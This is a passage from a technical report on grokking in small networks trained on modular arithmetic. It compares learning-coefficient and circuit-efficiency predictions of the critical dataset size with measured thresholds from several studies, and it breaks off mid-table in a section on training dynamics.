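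Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, dispute the efficiency theory by name. They trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the table for p = 113 until it grokked, then used distillation, training a second network on arithmetic modulo 107 partly from the first network's output probabilities. The second network generalized from as little as 20% of its table, without weight decay and while its norm kept growing. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to grokking.

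Their experiment shows that a network can generalize while its norm rises, but efficiency concerns the norm needed to produce a given logit. Without weight decay, a network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its logits, which increases its norm whichever circuit it uses. A counterexample would be a rule that needs more norm than memorizing does at the same logit size. The teacher also gives the student information that the training labels lack. Without a teacher or weight decay, networks trained on 30% of the table did not grok in 15,000 iterations, which fits the view that weight decay helps.

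### Other penalties

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) replaced ordinary weight decay with other penalties. One was the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions with many zeros. Another was the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours matrices of low rank. When a network was trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, both penalties produced grokking much as weight decay does. With the ℓ1 penalty, the Euclidean norm, which the efficiency theory uses, increased even though the network generalized.

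They also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay after memorization is proportional to 1/(step size × penalty strength). In the fit in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, the delay also shrinks as step size and weight decay increase, but the exponents are −0.50 for step size and −0.64 for weight decay, rather than the theorem's −1 for both. The theorem covers plain gradient descent with small penalties, so it may not describe those runs closely.

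The choice of penalty can also change the critical dataset size. Notsawo and colleagues studied a linear problem with 100 unknown numbers, only five of which were nonzero. With 30 measurements and an ℓ1 penalty, gradient descent first fitted the measurements and much later recovered the true numbers. With a squared penalty, it fitted the measurements but found the wrong numbers. In some runs with the squared penalty, test error changed abruptly without real generalization.

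With N random measurements, the squared Euclidean norm of the wrong, memorizing solution is on average N% of the true solution's, so memorizing gives the smaller Euclidean norm until N reaches 100. At 30 measurements the share is 30%, but the true solution already has the smaller ℓ1 norm (own calculation).

The efficiency argument still holds after this change if efficiency means output per unit of the penalty used in training. Varma and colleagues had already proved, for a simplified model, that training gives more strength to efficient circuits under a family of norms. The critical size then depends on both the task and the penalty, so a threshold measured with weight decay may not hold for another regularizer.

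The two solutions of the linear problem have the same learning coefficient, λ = 15 (own calculation), because both lie on the same flat surface of exact fits and 30 directions change the loss at each. Any preference between them therefore has to come from the penalty or the prior.

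## Whether a network must choose between the two solutions

A network's scores are sums of contributions from many hidden units, so some units could store examples while others compute the rule. The arguments from λ and from parameter norm leave out such mixtures, because they compare a network that only memorizes with one that only applies the rule. Kaarel and Dmitry mention a common version of this view, in which grokking is a direct competition between a large basin for the rule and small basins for memorization. If a mixture has the lowest free energy, N* no longer marks a switch from one pure solution to the other.

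### A network as a collection of circuits

Dmitry Vaintrob developed a picture of this kind in a 2025 series of online posts that includes *The generalization phase diagram*. He treats a trained network as a collection of circuits whose predictions add up. Each circuit has a complexity and lowers the log of the error by some amount. Vaintrob calls this reduction per unit of complexity "efficiency", but it differs from output per unit of norm, so "return" is a safer name. The reciprocal of the return is his version of the learning coefficient.

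His example is a program that conjugates French verbs. One routine handles all the regular verbs of a class, while each irregular verb needs its own routine. A programmer who is short of computer memory keeps the regular routine and drops the irregular ones.

As the tolerated error shrinks, the best program adds circuits in order of their return, and circuits that store single examples come last. Storing an example is always possible and has a return of about 1/N, because it corrects one of the N training examples, so a circuit with a lower return isn't worth adding. For modular addition, this gives the simple formula for N* again. By the 2023 estimates, the rule for p = 113 is as complex as about 904 stored examples. Its return is therefore higher than that of storage once N exceeds 904, and 14 times higher on the full table (own calculation).

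Other tasks have circuits between a full rule and a pure lookup. In one of Vaintrob's examples, a program must flag ten-letter strings that begin with any prefix on a list. With an alphabet of n letters, the list contains one single-letter prefix, n two-letter prefixes, n² three-letter prefixes and so on. Each group covers the same share of all strings but takes n times as much memory as the group before it. This task has a series of critical dataset sizes. If n = 100, a two-letter prefix matches more than one training string on average only if the training set has more than 10,000 strings, and a three-letter prefix only if it has more than a million (own calculation).

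The DeepMind explanation of grokking relies on modular addition having no solution between memorization and generalization. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* says so, but a footnote mentions one possible intermediate solution, a lookup table that gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. If trained on 30% of all pairs, this lookup table would answer about 30% of the unseen pairs correctly (own calculation).

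Since circuits drop out at different tolerances, the estimate of λ should depend on the tolerance. *Memorization-generalization in practice* predicts that as the sampling temperature gradually rises, the estimate will stay flat over long stretches and jump whenever a group of circuits with the same return has been lost to noise. Standard estimates use only one temperature, which Vaintrob places just above the scale of memorization.

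Changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which leaves λ unchanged, since λ is defined in the limit of zero tolerance. At any finite temperature, however, the sampler explores a region of finite size, and that size can affect which directions matter.

### When a mixture has the lowest free energy

Suppose that 10% of the answers in a training set are exceptions to the rule. One circuit implements the rule, adds 2,000 nats of complexity and gets the other 90% right. Storing any single example adds 5 nats, and getting one wrong adds 10. These figures are invented and do not change with N. The free energies in nats are then as follows (own calculation):

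| N | Everything memorized | Rule only | Rule plus stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 2,100 |
| 444 | 2,220 | 2,444 | 2,222 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,250 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The two pure solutions have equal free energy at 500 examples, but the mixture already has lower free energy than either. Its free energy drops below that of full memorization just above 444 examples, and the rule on its own never has the lowest free energy. In general, the mixture is best when the rule adds less free energy than storing all the examples it covers, and storing an exception adds less than getting it wrong.

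The change at 444 examples is still abrupt. Each additional example raises the log odds of the rule by 4.5 nats on average, so its share of the posterior rises from 1% to 99% within about two examples (own calculation). A network can therefore contain both mechanisms and still acquire the rule at a sharp threshold.

In the case assumed in the original argument, there are no exceptions and the rule fits perfectly. Each stored example then adds 5 nats and saves none, so the mixture is worse than the pure rule.

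Whether the best network stores exceptions depends on the temperature. At N = 1,000, it drops them if the penalty per error is below 5 nats, and it also drops the rule if the penalty is below 2.2 nats (own calculation). The memorized examples are lost first, as in Vaintrob's picture.

Storing random exceptions does not help at ordinary temperature. For p = 113 with 10% random wrong answers, a rule that reserves 10% of its probability for errors has an average loss of about 0.80 nats per example. This equals the information content of the labels, so no model can do better on average (own calculation). Storing the exceptions helps only at a lower temperature, as in the earlier comparison of memorizing with guessing.

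Vaintrob warns that real training tends to find the least complex circuits first, rather than adding circuits in order of return, so memorized examples appear early even though they have the lowest return. He expects measurements of return to be fairly clean in small models, but the relation between complexity and training time to be messier. He concedes that even simple programs don't always divide neatly into separate circuits.

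### Tables with wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) showed such mixtures in trained networks. In *To grok or not to grok*, they replaced some of the answers in the training set with random ones. No rule for addition can predict these answers, so a network that reproduces them must have memorized them.

Their standard network had 500 hidden units that square their input. They trained it on addition modulo 97 with squared error, for 2,000 steps of AdamW on the full training set. In the main runs, the network saw half of the table and 35% of the labels were random, which is about 1,650 corrupted examples out of 4,700 (own calculation). The outcome depended on weight decay:

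| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Corrupted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 100% | close to 100% | memorized |
| 5 | between 70% and 90% | close to 100% | partly memorized |
| 15 | about 65% | close to 100% | answered by the rule |
| 20 | chance, after an initial success | chance, after an initial success | lost with everything else |

Without weight decay, the network learned the rule and also memorized the wrong labels. With a weight decay of 15, it gave the true sum even for training examples with wrong labels, so it scored higher on the test set than on the training set. It first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both sets, and then its training accuracy fell from 100% to about 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. With a weight decay of 20, the network went through similar stages before weight decay shrank its weights to almost zero.

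Doshi and colleagues also located the two mechanisms. Hidden units that take part in the trigonometric rule have periodic weights, dominated by a single frequency, while memorizing units have weights spread over many frequencies. In the network trained without weight decay, this measure split the units into two groups. When the researchers removed the least periodic units one at a time, accuracy on the corrupted examples fell, while test accuracy stayed high. Removing the most periodic units first had the opposite effect. This is strong causal evidence for two sub-networks, although the division isn't perfectly clean, because with little or no weight decay the less periodic units also cancel small errors in the rule's output.

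The scores for corrupted examples show that the two mechanisms add together. They have one peak at the wrong label and another at the true sum. Without weight decay, the peak at the wrong label is higher. With a weight decay of 5, the two peaks are similar in height, and at 15 the peak at the wrong label almost disappears.

A penalty on the norm accounts for this trend. Suppose that storing an exception lowers the summed loss by g and adds q to the squared norm. With weight decay of strength α, storing it lowers the penalized loss only if g/N exceeds αq/2 (own calculation). Stronger weight decay and larger training sets should therefore both remove stored exceptions. Doshi and colleagues found that networks resisted corruption better on larger training sets. But on the largest ones, networks corrected some of the wrong labels even without weight decay, which this inequality can't explain.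 Smaller batches also helped networks ignore wrong labels, so noise in training probably acts as a further penalty.

Weight decay had a similar effect in one-layer transformers and three-layer networks, which needed it to ignore all the corrupted labels. Networks trained with cross-entropy corrected labels only within a narrow range of weight decay. Stronger weight decay also let the standard network generalize from a smaller part of the table but hardly changed the threshold for ungrokking. The 2,000-step limit could explain that difference, since weak weight decay slows grokking.

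These results rule out the claim that a network must always choose between the two solutions. They are weaker evidence about clean tables, where the rule fits every example, so a network can fit them all without storing any.

### When the optimum contains one circuit or both

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealized version of their simulation of fixed lookup tables, extended to any number of circuits that give identical scores on the training examples. A circuit with parameter norm P at strength 1 has norm w^(1/κ)·P at strength w, where the constant κ describes how quickly outputs grow with the weights. For example, doubling every weight in a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases multiplies the output by 2^κ.

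For ordinary weight decay, the theorem gives two cases:

- If κ is at least 2, only the circuit with the smallest P keeps any strength.
- If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

The circuits are interchangeable on the training data, so only the penalty matters, and it grows as w^(2/κ) for a circuit of strength w. With κ = 1, using two equally efficient circuits at half strength instead of one at full strength halves the penalty. With κ = 4, the same split raises it by 41% (own calculation).

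The value of κ also determines how gradually the optimum changes with the dataset. If the squared norm of the memorizing circuit grows in proportion to N, the ratio of the rule's strength to the memorizing circuit's is (N/N*)^(κ/(2−κ)) when κ is below 2. The rule's share of the total strength is then as follows (own calculation):

| N/N* | κ = 1.2 | κ = 1.8 | κ above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.2% | 0% |
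| 0.9 | 46% | 28% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 54% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | 74% | 99.8% | 100% |

Test accuracy can hide these differences. In the simulation, the memorizing circuit gives a confident wrong answer to every test input, so all test answers become correct at once when the rule's share passes 50%. That happens at N* in every column, even for κ = 1.2, where the internal change is gradual. In a real network, the strength of the wrong answers varies between inputs, which spreads the rise in accuracy over a range of dataset sizes.

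The starting point matters only above κ = 2, where each circuit on its own is a local minimum and a network can get stuck with the less efficient one. Below κ = 2, there is a single minimum, and every starting point should lead to it (own calculation).

The transformers do not fit either case well. In the ungrokking runs, the ratio of the rule's logits to the memorizing logits rose smoothly across six orders of magnitude as the dataset grew. If the formula above applies, that change between 390 and 1,494 examples corresponds to a κ of about 1.8 (own calculation). This suggests that the networks mix the two solutions, but in proportions that change quickly near N*.

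However, the starting point affected the results, which should not happen with κ below 2. Networks that started from the rule had about 70% test accuracy at 800 to 1,000 examples, while a semi-grokking run from random weights had that accuracy at about 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because initialization and training affect which circuits a network finds. The networks that started from the rule also ended with a lower training loss, so the others had not reached the best available minimum.

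Doshi and colleagues' standard network has κ = 3, because doubling all its weights multiplies the output by eight (own calculation). The network combines the rule with memorization, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule and a lookup table give different scores on corrupted training examples. The main example of coexistence was also trained without weight decay, and the theorem doesn't apply without a weight penalty.

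### Telling a switch from a crossover

If memorization and generalization were two phases, networks near the threshold would fall into the two groups that the original argument predicts, one with the rule and one without. Adding examples would change how many networks belong to each group, but would hardly change the characteristics of either group. Over some range of N, networks that started from the rule could keep it while networks that started from memorization failed to find it.

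In a smooth crossover, the networks would form a single group. Each would contain some of both mechanisms, and the rule's share would rise steadily with N, whatever the starting point. Stored exceptions don't distinguish a smooth crossover from a sharp switch, because a network can store them on either side of the switch.

A test should measure the rule's share of the logits or the periodicity of the weights, because test accuracy can jump even when the internal change is gradual. The phase diagrams of Doshi and colleagues do not settle whether a network must choose between the two solutions. The researchers define phases by cut-offs such as 90% test accuracy, which would produce boundaries even if networks shifted gradually from one solution to the other. Their grid is also coarse, with neighbouring dataset sizes about 470 examples apart (own calculation). The two groups they found were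 groups of units within one network, not separate networks.

The smooth logit ratio in the DeepMind transformers is the most direct evidence for a crossover. It is not conclusive, because all of those runs started with networks that had already learned the rule, and the method tends to attribute some of the memorizing circuit's output to the rule. Varying p, which changes the size of the table, would give a stronger test. As the table grows, a true switch should narrow relative to N*, while a crossover should keep roughly the same relative width.

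## Measured data thresholds compared with the prediction

For addition modulo 113, the coefficients measured in 2023 give a predicted N* of 904 examples, or 7% of the table. Experiments on the same task have found thresholds from under 1,000 examples to more than 5,000. They used different networks, training budgets and definitions of success, so any comparison has to account for these differences.

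### Thresholds in the experiments

In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), which shares three authors with *Omnigrok*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues asked when the training examples determine the network's internal representation. Their task was to add two numbers from 0 to 9, without wrap-around. Counting a + b and b + a as one example gives 55 examples. The network turns each number into a trained vector, adds the two vectors and passes the sum to a decoder that gives the answer.

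Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. If the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, it can get both right only if the vectors for 6 and 8 have the same sum as the vectors for 5 and 9. Each such pair of examples gives a linear equation that the vectors must satisfy. With enough independent equations, the vectors for the ten numbers must lie at equal steps along a line, and the network then also answers the unseen sums correctly.

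In this theory, the probability that the examples determine the line rises steeply at about 40% of the data, or 22 examples. At the same fraction, trained networks started to find the line within 10,000 steps. Counting equations explains this threshold. Placing ten numbers on a line takes eight equations, because the starting point and step size are free. Twenty-two random examples contain 13.7 different sums on average, leaving 8.3 equations (own calculation).

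The 40% figure is specific to p = 10. For large p, the same count gives a threshold of at least 2.2p examples. For p = 113, that is about 250 of the 6,441 unordered pairs, or 4% (own calculation). So a threshold that grows roughly in proportion to p can arise without competition from memorization.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on tasks such as (a·b + c·d) mod M, where all four inputs are digits from 0 to 9. The table has 10,000 entries regardless of M, the number of possible answers. Ootani counted a run as successful if its accuracy on unseen inputs reached 70%. For M = 7, none of three runs succeeded with 500 training examples, and all three did with 1,000. For M = 10, four of ten runs succeeded with 2,000 examples, and all ten did with 3,000.

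Changing the formula to ((a + b)·(c + d)) mod M made much less difference than changing M. With 2,000 examples, all ten runs on each formula succeeded for M = 8, but for M = 10 only four succeeded on one formula and three on the other. Ootani concludes that the threshold depends more on the number of possible answers than on the structure of the task.

Repeated problems among the inputs could also explain why the thresholds for M = 7 and M = 10 differ, but this explanation fails on a three-digit task. Modulo 7, the digits 7, 8 and 9 are equivalent to 0, 1 and 2, so the 10,000 inputs contain only 7⁴ = 2,401 distinct problems. 500 random examples cover about 18% of these, and 1,000 cover 32%. For M = 10, every input is a distinct problem, and the threshold is at 20% to 30% (own calculation). The two thresholds may therefore be the same when measured as a share of distinct problems. On the three-digit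 task, (a·b + c) mod M, with 300 of the 1,000 possible examples, all ten runs succeeded for M = 6 and none for M = 5, even though M = 5 has fewer distinct problems. With 600 examples, the success rate did fall with M, from 100% for M up to 8 to 50% for M = 9 and 30% for M = 10.

Two more experiments used addition modulo 113. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that a one-layer transformer stayed below 50% test accuracy with 1,000 or 1,500 examples but grokked with 2,000. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on many primes p, including 113. Their threshold is the data fraction at which a statistic of the hidden representations takes the same value for every p, so it is not a cut-off in test accuracy.

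*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) examines networks near the boundary for moduli 23, 71 and 127. For modulus 127, networks trained on 20% of the table learned the rule at some learning rates but not at others.

The table lists these thresholds next to those of Varma and colleagues. The outcome changes or varies within each range shown. The example counts for Bi and colleagues and some of the percentages were calculated for this report.

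| Source | Task | Network and training | Threshold, examples | Share of table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | a + b, numbers 0 to 9 | trained vectors and decoder; 10,000 steps | 22 | 40% |
| Varma and colleagues | addition mod 113 | one-layer transformer, AdamW; starts from the rule | 800–1,000 | 6–8% |
| Varma and colleagues | addition mod 113 | same; starts from random weights, up to millions of passes | 1,500–2,050 | 12–16% |
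| Zhu and colleagues | addition mod 113 | one-layer transformer; groks near step 3,500 | 1,500–2,000 | 12–16% |
| Bi and colleagues | addition mod 113 | two-layer transformer, AdamW; 40,000 steps | 4,980–5,340 | 39–42% |
| Tian | addition mod 127 | two-layer quadratic network, Adam | near 3,225 | near 20% |
| Ootani | (a·b + c·d) mod 7 | small transformer, AdamW; up to 1,500 passes | 500–1,000 | 5–10% |
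| Ootani | (a·b + c·d) mod 10 | same | 2,000–3,000 | 20–30% |

For p = 113 alone, the thresholds differ by a factor of about six. The starting point accounts for part of this, since networks that begin with the rule keep it on datasets too small for new networks to learn it from. Training settings matter too. Bi and colleagues found that the boundary for p = 113 moved with the strength of weight decay, although the ungrokking threshold of Varma and colleagues did not.

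### Growth with the modulus

Testing whether the threshold grows in proportion to p, as the 2023 slopes suggest, requires keeping the network and training procedure the same while p changes. Bi and colleagues did this with 13 primes from 53 to 251, then with six primes from 149 to 397 on a finer grid of training fractions. They trained 50 networks at each setting.

The boundary was at about 39% of the table in the wider sweep and 42% in the finer one, with no significant drift as p grew. If the fraction is constant, the number of examples at the boundary grows as p². In the table below, the corrected prediction is the value of N at which λ_gen log N equals N log p, for λ_gen between 4p and 8p (own calculation).

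| p | Simple prediction, 8p | Corrected prediction | 39% to 42% of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 424 | 305–700 | 1,100–1,170 |
| 113 | 904 | 610–1,380 | 4,980–5,340 |
| 397 | 3,176 | 2,020–4,460 | 61,500–65,900 |

The measured boundary is less than three times the simple prediction at p = 53 but about twenty times at p = 397. If the threshold had grown in proportion to p, the boundary would have fallen from 39% to about 5% over this range (own calculation), and a drop that large would have been noticed. If the boundary reflects N*, then λ_gen/c must grow as p², which contradicts the slopes measured in 2023.

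The training budget may have hidden some of the drift. Each network had at most 40,000 steps, with 512 examples per step. At the boundary, this allows about 19,000 passes through the training set for p = 53 but only about 310 for p = 397 (own calculation). With fewer passes, a network may need a larger dataset to generalize. Bi and colleagues also kept the hidden representations at 128 dimensions, which they warn could become a bottleneck at larger p.

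In other experiments, a smaller fraction of the table was enough as p grew. In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi, Li and colleagues trained networks with one layer of squaring units by gradient descent on 2p^(5/3) examples. The networks generalized for p = 113, 233, 313 and 433. The training set was 41% of the table for p = 113 and 26% for p = 433 (own calculation). These sizes were large enough for generalization, so the true thresholds may be lower.

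Tian also used squaring units and found that the required fraction of the data fell as the modulus p grew, roughly in proportion to log p / p. The number of examples would then grow as p log p. If the boundary is at 20% for p = 127, this relation gives 31% for p = 71 and 71% for p = 23 (own calculation). The pattern held for prime and composite moduli and for several other groups.

The four growth laws differ a lot over the range that Bi and colleagues tested. From p = 53 to p = 397, the threshold grows by the following factors (own calculation):

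| Growth law | Factor |
|---|---|
| p | 7.5 |
| p log p | 11 |
| p^(5/3) | 29 |
| p² | 56 |

Tian's result is close to the predicted growth in proportion to p, but the transformer result is far from it, so the prediction fails at least for this transformer and this training budget. The two networks differ in architecture, loss and weight decay, and it's unclear which of these causes the difference.

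### Bounds on the data a network needs

Mathematical bounds also give different growth rates, depending on how a network learns. Mohamadi and colleagues start with the lazy regime, in which the network behaves like a kernel method: it predicts from weighted similarities between a new input and the training inputs, using a similarity measure fixed in advance. Their theorem covers permutation-equivariant kernel methods, for which renaming the symbols in the training data changes the learned function only by the same renaming. The method has this property when the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols.

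For such methods, there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every training set of fewer than Cp² examples, the expected squared error over the full table is at least half that of always predicting zero. These methods therefore need a constant fraction of the table to reach a low squared error. The proof doesn't bound accuracy, because a network with a large squared error can still give the right answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues expect a similar result for accuracy but haven't proved one.

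This explanation may not apply to the constant fraction in the transformer experiments, because those transformers were trained with AdamW. Mohamadi and colleagues note that nobody has shown that AdamW follows a kernel method early in training, as gradient descent does.

Once the hidden features can change, fewer examples are enough. The first result of this kind concerns a modified task, in which the network reads a triple (a, b, c) and should output p if c is the correct sum and 0 otherwise. There are p³ triples. The theorem applies to quadratic networks with at least 8p hidden units that fit all n training triples exactly, and whose largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of such a network, relative to always predicting zero, is at most of order

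(p²/n) · (log³ n + (1/p) log(1/δ)).

Slightly more than p² triples are enough, while a kernel method needs a constant fraction of p³. An ordinary example, with its p scores, contains the same information as p triples, so p² triples correspond to about p ordinary examples. This is the same growth as N*, up to logarithmic factors (own calculation). The comparison is only suggestive, because the theorem assumes that the triples are drawn independently, and the p triples in an ordinary example all have the same a and b.

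For ordinary examples, the theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues gives a weaker bound. Suppose that the width is at most a constant times p and that no weight exceeds a constant R. With high probability, the test error rate is then at most

(share of training examples with a margin below p) + Õ(√(p^(5/3)/n)).

If the network scores the correct answer at least p higher than any wrong answer on every training example, about p^(5/3) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Mohamadi and colleagues constructed a network with this margin. In their experiments, gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight also kept the weights from growing with p.

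Tian derived a bound by following how each hidden unit learns. In this account, the output layer first fits the training data using random hidden features. The hidden units then start to learn, at first independently of one another. A unit with incoming weights w increases the energy

E(w) = ½ ‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²,

where X holds the training inputs, Ỹ the correct answers with their averages subtracted, and σ is the unit's nonlinearity. The energy is high when the unit's output helps to predict the answers. For squaring units with weights of fixed length, trained on the full table for an odd modulus, every local maximum is a wave of a single frequency, which is the kind of feature the trigonometric rule uses.

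If the training set is a random sample, some of these maxima may disappear. Tian's theorem says that they remain, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≳ d² M log(M/δ).

M is the number of elements in the group, and d is the feature's dimension (1 for modular addition). The ≳ sign omits a constant factor. If that constant is 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 870 examples for p = 113 and 1,000 for p = 127 (own calculation). The real constant is probably larger, since networks trained on p = 127 were still near the boundary with 3,225 examples.

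For groups with two-dimensional features, the bound is four times as large for the same number of possible answers. This suggests that task structure can matter more than it did in Ootani's experiments, which compared only formulas in modular arithmetic.

None of these upper bounds depends on λ_mem. They show how much data is enough to preserve the rule's features or to make a well-fitted network generalize. A measured threshold proportional to p, or to p log p, would therefore fit both Tian's theory and the argument from learning coefficients.

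N* does not depend on the learning rate, but in Tian's theory the learning rate can affect which solution the network reaches near the boundary. For p = 127 and 3,225 examples, Tian found that Adam reached a generalizing solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but a non-generalizing one with much higher energy at 0.005. Tian explains this by saying that both kinds of maximum exist near the boundary. Small steps keep a unit close to the single-frequency maximum, while large steps can carry it away to a higher, memorizing one. On this account, the energy already favours memorization at that dataset size, and the small learning rate keeps the network from reaching the memorizing maximum.

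Dmitry reported the opposite effect, with networks more likely to get stuck memorizing at low learning rates. Tian suggests that high rates help the output layer fit quickly at the start and low rates help later when data is scarce, so both observations could be right.

### The numerical prediction for p = 113

With the 2023 slopes, N* for p = 113 is 8 × 113 = 904 examples. This is in the middle of the range of 800 to 1,000 examples at which the ungrokking runs of Varma and colleagues ended with about 70% test accuracy, although neither slope was fitted to those runs (own calculation). The agreement is striking, but it depends on several assumptions:

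- The rule's coefficient keeps growing linearly beyond p = 53, the largest prime measured, to more than twice that size.
- The ratio λ_gen/c is the same in the one-layer transformer as in the smaller network of the 2023 measurements, which had no attention and a different number of parameters.
- The cost of storing one example is the same with 113 possible answers as in the random tables, where the agreement was good only up to 25.
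- The sampler's errors affect both coefficients by the same factor, so that they cancel in the ratio.
- The formula λ log N is accurate for both solutions at about 900 examples.
- The sizes at which a trained network loses the rule are close to the size at which the two solutions have equal free energy.

The fifth assumption already failed for the Gaussian lookup table. A more careful prediction is the corrected range of 610 to 1,380 examples, or higher with the prior's penalty for selecting the rule included. Ungrokking at almost any dataset size in the middle of the experiment's range would have agreed with this prediction.

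The last assumption affects which experiment should be used to test the prediction. Because the outcome depends on where training starts, the dataset size at which the free energies are equal may lie anywhere between the ungrokking threshold (about 800 examples in these transformers) and the threshold for training from random weights (about 2,050). The simple prediction falls near the lower end of this range.

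Repeating the ungrokking experiment at other moduli would test the formula better than the single match at p = 113. The formula 8p gives thresholds of 424 examples for p = 53 and 1,688 for p = 211. If ungrokking instead happens at a constant 7% of the table, the thresholds would be about 200 and 3,150 (own calculation). These differences are large enough to detect even with noisy curves. So far, the match at p = 113 shows that the learning coefficients give a threshold of the right order of magnitude for one experiment, but it is weak evidence for the formula.

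### The width of the transition

The argument also predicts that the rule's share of the posterior rises from 1% to 99% within one to three additional examples, but measured transitions are much wider. In the ungrokking runs, test accuracy fell across a range of several hundred examples. Some networks trained from random weights stopped at middling accuracy with dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. In Ootani's task with M = 10, a thousand additional examples raised the number of successful runs from four out of ten to all ten.

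Differences between random training sets explain only part of why the observed transitions are wider than predicted. If the storage needed per example varied so much that its standard deviation equaled its average, the total for 900 independent examples would still have a standard deviation of only about 3%, equivalent to 30 examples. Across many training sets, the transition from 1% to 99% would then take about 140 examples (own calculation). This is far wider than the prediction for a single training set, but still narrower than the observed transitions.

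Chance during training also widens the curves. Ootani trained networks on (a + b) mod 10 with 300 random seeds, once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Yet 49 of the 300 seeds switched between success and failure, while the overall success rate hardly changed (74 against 81). The posterior can therefore have a sharp threshold even if the transition in the success rate is wide, but a wide transition is not evidence of one.

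Most experiments also vary the training set size in steps too large to detect a change that happens within a few examples. Even the finer sweep by Bi and colleagues used steps of 1% of the table, which is 222 examples for p = 149 and 1,576 for p = 397 (own calculation).

Their analysis tests sharpness differently, with a method physicists use to study phase transitions in small samples of matter. In a finite system, even a true transition looks gradual, but as the system grows, the transition sharpens and the fluctuations near it keep growing, whereas in a smooth crossover they level off.

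Bi and colleagues treated p as the size of the system and the training fraction as the control variable. To measure order inside a network, they collected its hidden representations of held-out inputs and divided the variance along the five strongest directions by the variance along all the others. The logarithm of this ratio, m, is high when the representations have a simple structure. They averaged m over the end of each training run.

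For each p and training fraction, they then calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets are averages over the 50 networks. At a true transition, curves of U for different system sizes should cross at nearly the same training fraction. They did, and this is where the 39% and 42% come from. The crossings were spread over 5.7 percentage points in the wider sweep and 1.9 in the finer one. The curves of m also became steeper as p grew.

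To test against a smooth crossover, Bi and colleagues fitted the peak variance of m between networks with two formulas, one in which it grows as a power of p and one in which it levels off. The growth formula scored better on the AIC, a standard measure for comparing models, by 11.4 in the wider sweep and 16.8 in the finer one. The second difference corresponds to a relative likelihood of about 4,400 to 1 (own calculation).

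This is good evidence against the levelling-off curve they tested, but weaker evidence against crossovers in general, because they tried only one such curve and p varied by less than a factor of eight. The ratio used to calculate m has no upper limit, so its variance could grow partly because well-trained networks reach higher values of m at larger p. All 50 networks at each setting shared one training set, which removes variation between datasets but makes each point depend on a single draw of the data.

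The analysis doesn't establish whether this transition is first-order or continuous. In a first-order transition, two distinct states coexist at the threshold and the system jumps from one to the other, whereas in a continuous transition one state changes gradually into the other up to a critical point. In the argument for N*, the transition between the memorizing and generalizing regions is first-order.

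In the wider sweep, the lowest value of U extrapolated to almost exactly zero for very large p, which suggests a continuous transition, although the uncertainty was 0.16. In the finer sweep, it extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11, and a negative value is a sign of a first-order transition. But networks near the boundary did not form two groups, as the distribution of m had a single peak both for p = 307 at 42% of the table and for p = 397 at 40%. Bi and colleagues therefore describe the order of the transition as unresolved. The results lack the main feature that would identify separate memorizing and generalizing phases, though the measured settings may have been just outside the range where both occur.

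On natural language, test accuracy changes more gradually with dataset size. Zhu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to classify IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews, using large initial weights and weak weight decay to induce grokking. On IMDB, test accuracy rose from about 67% below their critical data size to about 80% above it. On Yelp, cutting the training data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%.

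They suggest that larger datasets and more complicated representations make the change smoother. This fits Vaintrob's picture of many circuits between a full rule and a lookup table, each with its own critical dataset size. No single rule classifies every review, so the formula for N* has no single λ_gen to use.

In experiments on IMDB, Zhu and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 16 to 256 units and found that larger networks needed more data to reach the same accuracy. The argument predicts this if λ_gen grows with width while the complexity of memorizing each example stays fixed. But larger networks also started with a larger total norm, and a large initial norm delays generalization on its own.

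## Equilibrium preference and training dynamics

The solution an optimizer reaches in an experiment depends on its starting point and the limited number of training steps, neither of which affects the posterior. This could explain much of the spread in the measured thresholds for addition modulo 113.

### Two basins and a barrier

Imagine free energy as a landscape with two valleys, one for memorizing solutions and one for the rule, and a ridge between them. The posterior odds depend only on the valleys, however high the ridge is. A network that trains with some noise, on the other hand, has to get over the ridge by chance. By the usual law for such escapes, which chemists call the Arrhenius law, the average wait is

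t ≈ τ · e^B

where B is the height of the ridge above the starting valley, measured in units of the noise, and τ is the time between attempts.

In the table below, the rule's valley is always 7 nats lower, so the odds are about 1,100 to 1 in every row. Only the barrier changes. The barriers are invented, and the network makes one attempt per training step (own calculation):

| Barrier from the memorizing side | Average steps to leave memorization | Networks that leave within 100,000 steps | Average steps to leave the rule |
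|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | nearly all | 160,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99% | 24 million |
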